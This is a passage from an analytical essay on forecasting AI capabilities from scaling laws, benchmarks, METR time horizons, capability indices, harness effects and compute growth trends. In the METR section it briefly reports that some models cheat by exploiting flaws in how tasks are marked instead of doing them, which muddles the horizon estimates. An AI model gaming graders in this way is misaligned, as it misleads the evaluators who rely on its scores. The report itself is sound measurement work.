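The reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also leaves a practical problem. A sum with nine of its ten digits right is still wrong, so anyone who needs the sum cares about the score for exactly correct answers, even if that score jumps. A smoother measure helps to forecast that score only if the forecaster knows how to convert one to the other. OpenAI managed this for part of HumanEval, where it had pass rates from many attempts at each problem. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based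 Language Models* (2025), the three researchers accepted that some real discontinuities could exist. Their argument about metrics convincingly explains many of the reported jumps, but it doesn't show that the next one will be visible in advance.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Multiple-choice questions seem as if they should be easier. The answer is short, so there is no long chain of tokens to get right, but the scores are still erratic. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn a model's probabilities into a score:

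1. The model gives the correct answer a probability, out of everything it could write next.
2. The tester ignores everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%.
3. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, which scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not.

Loss on the correct answer depends only on the probability the model gives that answer, while its score on a multiple-choice question also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1% and the most tempting wrong answer 0.05%. It scores 1 because the correct answer is the more likely of the two. A larger model has learned that both answers are plausible, and gives them 5% and 8%. The loss on the correct answer has improved from 6.9 to 3.0, but the score has dropped from 1 to 0.

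Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly a family's results correlated with training compute. On a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions when they used the probability from the first step. That share fell to about 40% after the second step and fell further after the third. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlations, because it also depends on the wrong options. This somewhat weakens the evidence from Du and colleagues, since the Brier score was one of their two continuous measures.

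Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions. If a model moves probability from one wrong option to another, its answer changes only if one of them was close to beating the correct option, so no matching gain elsewhere offsets the loss. They suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. It is unclear whether this could work, because although wrong options tend to gain probability together with the right one as compute grows, their probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also measured only single questions. The average score on a whole benchmark could still be fairly smooth, and studies of averages have reached conflicting results.

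### Why recent studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tasks from an earlier project, which had reported that task performance follows simple curves in loss. They looked for tasks that closely fit the form

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

where a, b and c are constants for each task. Only 18 of the 46 did, or 39%. On the other 28 the scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up.

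Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, came to a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, and predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log(Q) = A / C^α

Here Q is accuracy, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. The correction sets chance performance to 0% and a perfect score to 100%, so a score of 40% with four options becomes 20%. The formula resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, except that it takes the logarithm of the average accuracy instead of averaging the logarithms.

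Suppose the corrected accuracy is 20% at one compute budget and 40% at ten times that budget. The negative logarithms of these accuracies are 1.61 and 0.92, a fall of 43%. The formula repeats that percentage fall for every further factor of ten, which gives accuracies of 59%, 74% and 84%. Adding 20 points each time would give 60%, 80% and 100%. The two forecasts differ by only 1 point at the first step but by 16 at the third, so a successful short forecast is weak evidence for the shape of the curve further out.

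The ten-token example follows this formula exactly, because the negative logarithm of its exact score is ten times the loss. Krajewski and colleagues have no general explanation of why the formula should hold for real benchmarks.

The formula was fitted to scores on twelve benchmarks from runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, then used to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A more flexible formula with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points, although each formula was more accurate on six of the benchmarks.

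Krajewski and colleagues also tried the more common two-stage method, which first predicts the loss on the correct answers from compute and then predicts accuracy from that loss. Its two versions were wrong by 4.4 and 4.7 points on average, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula. Errors in the first stage carry over into the second. On one benchmark, a two-stage curve fitted the smaller runs better than the formula with a bend but predicted the larger ones worse.

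Hu and colleagues used a neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on data from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. From the first 20% of each new run, it predicted the scores for the rest. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves fitted separately to each task, even though the curves had the advantage of using the model's true future loss. The network also did better than the curves on 13 tasks that were not in its training data.

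About 90% of the improvement in that result came from using a flexible model and the run's earlier accuracy, without any information about loss. Adding the average loss gave no further benefit, but adding the probabilities of some 256,000 individual tokens accounted for the other 10%. Two models with the same average loss can distribute their errors quite differently.

| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
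|---|---|---|---|
| Predict task scores from | Loss on held-out text | Training compute | Early scores in the same run, and token probabilities |
| Tasks | 46 | 12 | 66 |
| Models | Earlier projects' models, trained on several datasets | Their own, trained to one recipe | Public training runs |
| Test | Whether a simple curve fits | Error on runs up to 6.7 times larger | Error on the remaining 80% of a run |
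| Result | 18 tasks fit (39%) | 2.0 points of error on average | 2.0 points of error on average |

The last two results are useful for different kinds of forecast. Krajewski and colleagues predicted the performance of larger models from smaller ones, which is what someone forecasting the next generation needs. Hu and colleagues predicted the rest of a training run that had already started. Their method picked the better of two runs 76.6% of the time and can help a developer decide whether to continue a run, but it can't forecast a model that nobody has begun to train.

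Several differences in setup could explain why Lourie and colleagues were so much more pessimistic:

- The formula. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as irregular if its scores stayed flat and then rose in an S shape, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its early part. The formula of Krajewski and colleagues can produce an S shape, so some of the same tasks might have counted as successes for them.
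- The tasks. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks and fitted their formula only to models at least five points above chance. The 46 tasks included some from BIG-Bench, and Lourie and colleagues did not leave out the hard ones.
- The range of models. One of the projects that Lourie and colleagues examined showed no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its models covered only a narrow range of loss, and a trend appeared in another project whose models covered more.
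- The test format. A benchmark of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one project and a curve that rose and fell in another. The projects used different prompts and different numbers of answer options.

Training data also matters, but it can't explain the 39%. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On one task, which collection seemed better depended on whether they measured loss on web text or on computer code. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss matches capability across changes in scale, design and even tokenizer as long as the training data stays the same, which would explain this result. But Lourie and colleagues report that most tasks were irregular even when they kept the training data and the text used to measure loss the same.

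The studies most likely disagree because they sampled different parts of the problem. If models share a training recipe and already do clearly better than guessing, a forecast over less than a tenfold increase in compute can be accurate to a few points. For a task picked without requiring those conditions, the chance that a simple curve works may be below one half. Krajewski and colleagues published their losses and scores, so someone could sort their tasks as Lourie and colleagues did to see how much of the disagreement is about definitions.

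### What a task curve must show before anyone extends it

A forecaster can check most of these conditions from the published results:

- Several models of different sizes score clearly above chance. On a four-option test with 100 questions, luck alone typically moves a guesser's score by about four points, so a model five points above chance may not have learned anything. With 1,000 questions, luck moves it by about 1.4 points.
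- Every model took the same test, with the same prompt, answer options and number of attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found that extra attempts raise scores on HumanEval, and raise them faster for models with more compute, so mixing one-attempt and ten-attempt scores changes the slope.
- The models had the same mixture of training data. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, scores on code and maths fell to chance, although general question answering still followed the formula.
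- The curve has predicted larger models that were not part of the fit, over a distance similar to the new forecast. Success at 6.7 times the compute says little about 1,000 times.
- The formula allows for a ceiling below 100% if the benchmark has mistakes in its answer key. If 5% of the listed answers are wrong, a model that always gives the right answer scores about 95%.
- The scores do not change direction within the range of the data. If they do, the forecaster needs a reason to expect the latest direction to continue.

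A curve that is still flat at chance meets none of the most important conditions and doesn't support a forecast in either direction. Measuring the loss on the correct answers may show whether the models are making hidden progress, as it did for the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, but it won't show how much more the models must improve to succeed at the task.

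## Judging curves drawn through released models

Forecasters outside the AI companies rarely have a controlled curve for the newest models. Most developers no longer disclose how much compute they used to train a frontier model, so outsiders plot the scores of whatever models they can test. These models differ in their training text, their post-training (any further training after the main run), the tools they can use, and the compute used per question. A line through their scores is an observational curve, and its slope mixes the effect of scale with the effects of every other difference between the models.

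Suppose that in each of two model families, ten times the training compute adds 10 points to a test score. The newer family also has better training data, which adds 15 points at any model size. A forecaster plots an older model that scores 40% and a newer one that used ten times the compute and scores 65%. The line between them rises by 25 points, of which compute contributed only 10. Extending the line assumes that the next tenfold increase in compute will also come with another 15 points from better data. That might happen, because developers keep improving their data, but the chart provides no evidence that it will.

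### A few factors behind many benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, tried to separate scale from the rest of the recipe. They collected the scores of 77 open models from 21 families on benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. Their method works like this:

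1. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sums of the scores that account for most of the differences between models. The best single sum was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, and it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.
2. Within each family, the main factor rises in nearly a straight line with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). The families differ in how high the line starts and how steeply it rises.
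3. An S-shaped curve then predicts the score on a harder task from the three factors, using models from all the families together.

This lets different models be placed on one scale. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP does as well as a model from Meta's open Llama-2 family would with 10²³, Ruan and colleagues plot it at 10²³ "Llama-2-equivalent" FLOP. Two model families that form separate lines on a chart of actual compute can then lie on a single curve.

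To test the method, they fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama-2 model and predicted the scores of 30 larger ones. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the three factors predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter because too many of the small models already had near-perfect scores. They published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The predictions held up well, which is better evidence for the method than the first test.

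They have less evidence on agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps. They accurately predicted GPT-4's score on two agent benchmarks from weaker models, but the test set for one benchmark contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the other only GPT-4.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the main factor with other predictors on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each predictor to older models and tested it on newer ones, calculating the factor without the benchmark they were predicting. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points with the factor and 10.2 with training compute. However, a forecaster can calculate the factor only for a model that has already been tested on several benchmarks. It helps predict how a model with known scores will do on a harder test, but not when a model with those scores will exist.

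A dominant common factor doesn't prove that the models have a single underlying ability. Among children of different ages, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly because both increase with age. The 77 models covered a wide range of sizes, so any two skills that improve with scale would correlate for the same reason.

### The upper edge of the scores

An average curve is of limited use to a developer who wants to know what a given amount of compute can achieve, because it averages in many models with poor post-training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead fitted a curve to the upper edge of the scores. They used about 5,000 existing model evaluations and more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks.

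Zhang and colleagues' curve estimates, for each amount of compute, the score that 98% of models do not exceed. The fitting program minimizes a total penalty, adding 0.98 for each point a model scores above the curve and 0.02 for each point a model scores below it. The total is lowest when about one model in fifty lies above the curve. Zhang and colleagues avoided using the single best score because unusual results are common on public leaderboards. Their curve therefore lies slightly below the frontier, whereas Moore drew his through the most complex chips.

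At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve gives 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

They then checked whether the curve stays in place as recipes improve. They fitted it to models from one period and tested it on models from the next three months, for three pairs of periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Too many new models beat the curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

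An error of two points matters because it could mean that 4% of models beat the curve instead of 2%, twice as many as intended. Knowing a model's compute also helped only modestly. Averaged over the benchmarks, the error in coverage was 2.2 points for the curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues tested only the range of compute that both periods shared, so their results support carrying the curve forward a few months at familiar sizes, but not extending it to larger models.

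They also compared models before and after post-training. Before post-training, models were already close to the upper edge on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but well below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Much of a released model's score in those two areas therefore comes from post-training, which a chart of pre-training compute does not show.

### Practice for the test

Later models may also score higher because their developers trained them on more material that resembles the test. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice science questions to the training text without including any from the benchmark. This is legitimate, and the model does get better at such questions. But if an older model wasn't trained on similar questions, the gap between their scores exaggerates how much more capable the newer one is in general.

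Zhang and colleagues cite Dominguez-Olmedo et al. (2024) as evidence that such effects can inflate the scores of newer models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose fine-tuning every model on the same practice material before comparing them. If this shrinks a 15-point gap to 3 points, about 12 points came from unequal practice. Fine-tuning requires access to a model's parameters, so outsiders usually cannot do it for the most capable models, whose parameters companies keep private.

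The rising edge in mathematics could come from practice or from better reasoning. A separate problem is that the actual questions may have leaked. Zhang and colleagues looked for signs of this in frontier models' scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and found no clear evidence that leakage had inflated the scores.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so it is hard to draw a long curve through scores on any one of them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by measuring the length of a task as the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a skilled person would.

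The version of the test in use for most of 2026 had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, and a program can check each result.

METR paid professionals to do most of the tasks and timed them. They had about five years of experience on average and got the same instructions as the models. METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task length, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If nobody completed a task, a researcher estimates its length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares these professionals to new hires, because they didn't know the project beforehand. Someone familiar with it would probably be faster.

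Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- p is the predicted chance of success on a task of length t.
- h is the time horizon. If t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%.
- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, roughly METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the formula gives:

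| Task length | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour | 82% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The same model therefore has an 80% time horizon of only about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR mostly reports the 50% figure because higher thresholds need far more data. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result completely.

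A 50% horizon describes a model's average success on tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Which of these groups a job falls into matters more to a buyer than the average success rate.

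### How much the horizon depends on a few tasks

METR's test has few very long tasks and none over 30 hours. For a strong model, most of the data come from tasks well below its horizon, and the fitted slope determines the task length at which the curve reaches 50% success. If a model succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 gives a horizon of 12 hours, while 0.7 gives about 8 hours and 0.5 gives about 20.

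In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake of this kind by removing a penalty on steep slopes from its fitting program. The penalty had made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected older models' horizons less.

The correction was small next to the other uncertainties that METR described in the same analysis, most of which it illustrated with Opus 4.6:

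- **Failures on easy tasks.** METR replaced all the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better. Without those failures, the program could fit a steeper curve.
- **A handful of tasks.** The model's horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, when METR left out the 34 tasks whose contents are public. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research-engineering tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at that type of work.
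- **Human timings.** About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are more likely to have lengths that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's rough correction was a reduction of about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

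METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of error than any of its modelling decisions. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours and did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

The scoring of cheating can matter even more. Some models exploit a flaw in the way a task is marked instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

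| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts left it with no results on several of the most informative long tasks, so the data don't support concluding that progress stopped after Opus 4.6, as the 11.3-hour estimate alone would suggest, or that it accelerated sharply, as the 270-hour estimate would.

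ErnestScribbler (2026) re-analysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts, which METR's averages omit, raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. The estimated growth rate changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the slope.

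Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying human task time by the same factor always represents the same gain in AI ability. When he let the relation between human time and difficulty for AI bend, it was almost flat from 2 to 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task is barely harder for these models than a 2-minute one. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover equal distances on METR's chart. The measured time horizon could grow faster as models cross the flat part and slower afterwards, even if the underlying rate of improvement stayed the same.

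METR revised the test in November 2026. The update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one human work week. METR considered the old test unreliable above 16 hours, so that test could not have reliably measured a horizon this long. METR's own account is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

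When a test gains new tasks, results from before and after the change may not belong on one line. METR last enlarged its test in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). Most of the new values were within the old intervals, which is reassuring, but those intervals were wide.

### One index from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gets round the short life of benchmarks in another way. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, even though few models have taken all of them. The method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers, known as item response theory:

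score = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A program estimates all these values together by finding the ones that best fit the known scores.

The following example has two benchmarks, both with a = 0.1. Capabilities are in points above the easy benchmark's difficulty.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
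|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not tested | +10 |
| Q | 88% | 50% | +20 |
| R | not tested | 73% | +30 |

Q took both tests, and its scores imply that the hard one is 20 points more difficult. That places R 20 points above P, although they have no test in common. This comparison depends entirely on Q. If Q's developer had given it extra training for the easy test, the hard test would seem more difficult than it is, and the comparison would overstate R's capability.

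A long curve contains many such links, from the benchmarks of 2023 to those of 2026, and errors can build up along it. The method also assumes that a single number describes each model. A model that is excellent at programming and poor at common sense gets a value in between, which depends on how many benchmarks of each kind it was tested on. The unit is arbitrary as well. A 10-point gain always means the same change in the odds of a correct answer on a given benchmark, but not the same change in usefulness.

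The choice of models affects the slope. OpenAI keeps its own version of the index, which has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch's has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The two figures cover different periods, so the gap between them is not good evidence that OpenAI is ahead of the trend.

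Anthropic's version shows a larger effect. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's progress on the index since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that the unreleased models don't fit that reading.

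Adding a company's best internal models to the end of a series makes the end steeper unless the earlier part also includes models that were still internal at the time. METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### What belongs to the model and what to its surroundings

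A released model usually runs inside a harness, also called a scaffold, which is the software that assembles its prompts, runs its tools, manages its memory and handles errors. Two teams can test the same model with different harnesses and get very different scores.

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its set of interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9% with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* lists the model's score as 99.9%.

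The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, so 37 points of the higher score depended on the harness. Those points can't be credited to the harness alone, because a weaker model might have gained nothing from it. Separating the two contributions would take at least four results, from an old model and a new one, each run with both harnesses. A forecaster who plots 99.9% after a series of scores from the standard harness will mistake a change of software for an advance in the model. The 62.7% figure is the right one for comparing models, though 99.9% may be more relevant for predicting what a customer with the whole product can do.

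Pimpale and colleagues found a gap almost as large in programming. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and limited it to 50 messages per problem. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best public scaffold using the same model solved 62.2%. The researchers therefore made two forecasts, one from models tested with their simple scaffold and another that also included the best public results. The first compares models more fairly, while the second follows the frontier but mixes improvements in models with improvements in scaffolds.

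METR's horizons also include this effect, because METR chooses a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks. This is sensible if the aim is to find out what each model can do, but it means two neighbouring points may differ in scaffold as well as model.

Even with the harness fixed, the amount of computing a model uses per question can change the ranking. On the Artificial Analysis index, another average of benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in November 2026 at its maximum setting. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi noted that the leading models tied at 62 at the next setting down. A curve through each company's best score could rise simply because companies let their models use more computing per question.

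### Ceilings and faulty questions

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, so a curve on a fixed benchmark flattens near the top however fast the models improve. Formulas like Epoch's correct for this by converting percentages to an open-ended scale, but near the ceiling they turn small changes in score into large changes in estimated capability. With a = 0.1, raising a score from 50% to 51% adds 0.4 points of capability, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 7. On a 100-question benchmark, one lucky answer near the top could therefore add as many points as half a year of progress at Epoch's rate.

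Mistakes in the answer key distort this scale too. Suppose one listed answer in ten is wrong, and the fit does not account for the resulting 90% ceiling. A model that would score 50% with a correct key scores 45%, which lowers its estimated capability by 2 points. A model that would score 98% scores 88%, which lowers its estimate by 19. Because the errors lower the best models' estimates most, progress seems to slow down even when it hasn't.

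Such faults are common even in prominent benchmarks. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its set of research-level mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest part, which leaves almost no room to measure a better model. A forecaster can't plot that result on the same curve as scores from the old version, because both the questions and the models changed.

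In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models most often failed, about 28% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training. Bad tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so the curve could have looked smooth while both errors grew.

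### One capability or many

Besides checking that a point is in the right place, a forecaster has to know how widely it applies beyond the tasks tested. METR's tasks come mainly from software, which suits AI training unusually well. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and a computer can check immediately whether a program works. It takes longer to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

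METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons across several domains, but at very different levels. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If two domains grow at the same rate but the second has a horizon a hundred times shorter, the second is nearly seven doublings behind. A forecaster can therefore apply the growth rate from software to a new domain with some confidence, but needs at least one measurement in that domain to set the starting level.

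Within a domain, results depend heavily on how clean the tasks are. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it. Its November update included tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

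The best data on real work come from inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of its own research tasks that agents completed without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages don't show how much success varied between kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A single capability score would not have predicted this spread, even though all of these are technical jobs in one company.

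In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do, because automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks. He also argues that the overstatement is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would imply.

He is right about the level. Applying METR's formula to the table, with each range represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours in October. A 40-hour work week is 18 times as long. His claim about growth is harder to confirm for the 50% horizon. The same calculation gives about 50 minutes in March, so the horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while METR's trend implies nearly fourfold growth. But the March figure requires extending the curve below the shortest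 tasks in the table. Using October's slope for March gives almost fivefold growth, which is faster than METR's trend. OpenAI's staff may also have handed over harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress.

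## Turning a scaling curve into dates

A curve of loss against compute shows what loss to expect from a given amount of compute, but not when anyone will use that much. A forecaster who wants a date also needs to forecast how fast compute will grow.

### Wright's law

Manufacturers have long had curves of this kind. In a 1936 study of aeroplanes, Wright found that the cost of making one fell by a constant percentage every time the total number built doubled. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, call this relation Wright's law. It is a power law:

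cost = a × X^(−w)

X is the number of units ever made, and a and w are constants for each product. Time does not appear in the formula, but it comes in if production grows steadily:

1. Suppose production has grown at a constant rate g for many years. The running total X then grows at the same rate, so X = X₀ × e^(gt), where t is time in years.
2. Putting this into Wright's law gives cost = a × X₀^(−w) × e^(−wgt).
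3. The first two factors are constant, so cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate of w × g.

For example, suppose cost falls 20% with each doubling of the total, which makes w about 0.32. If the total grows 40% a year, cost falls about 10% a year and halves in six and a half years. If growth in the total slows to 10% a year, cost still follows Wright's law, but it falls only 3% a year and takes 23 years to halve.

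When production grows steadily, past data can't show whether experience or the passage of time lowers the cost. Lafond and colleagues collected data on 51 products and technologies, and for most of them cumulative production followed a fairly smooth exponential. They consider a plain time trend just as good as Wright's law for forecasting business as usual, and easier to use. Wright's law is more useful for asking what happens if production changes, but only if production causes the fall in cost. Lower costs may also cause some of the growth in production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

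The same substitution turns a scaling law into a time trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years. Under Kaplan's compute law (exponent 0.050), each tenfold increase cuts loss by 11%, so loss falls 11% every 1.4 years. The growth rates below come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

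| Compute growth per year | What grew, or would grow, at this rate | Time for a tenfold increase | Fall in loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | Compute of frontier training runs since 2020 | 1.4 years | 7.7% |
| 4× | OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 years | 6.7% |
| 2.5× | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter since 2024 | 2.5 years | 4.5% |
| 1.49× | Training compute on a constant budget, with better chips each year | 5.8 years | 2.0% |

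Halving the loss would take about nine years at the first rate and 35 at the last, if Kaplan's formula held that far.

### The inputs that need their own forecasts

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough split of compute growth, like the one Moore made for chip density in 1975. The cost of training a frontier model has risen 3.5-fold a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has risen 1.49-fold. Multiplying them gives 5.2, close to the measured growth of 5. Counted in doublings, about three-quarters of the growth came from spending more money. (The split is approximate, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.)

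A forecaster who extends the fivefold trend is therefore mostly forecasting budgets, but several other inputs have to keep up as well:

- Training compute. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year, so a tenfold increase takes between 1.3 and 1.7 years. Companies have disclosed little since early 2025, so the latest part of the trend is the least certain.
- Training time. Part of the growth came from longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that they have lengthened 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months are not worth the cost. On current trends they reach that limit around 2027. Without this contribution, fivefold growth would drop to about 3.6-fold, unless developers used more chips to make up for it.
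- Spending. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected investment in AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The biggest cloud companies were increasing theirs by about 70% a year, far less than the 3.5-fold growth in the cost of a training run. Five more years of 3.5-fold growth would turn a $1 billion run into one costing over $500 billion.
- Chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the doubling time for the computing power of new AI chips at nine months. Growth was about sixfold a year in 2023, so it has already slowed once. Performance per dollar rises unevenly too. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.
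- Power and buildings. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a forecaster can already see much of the capacity that will open in the next two years. The largest known site has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year for the largest single site.
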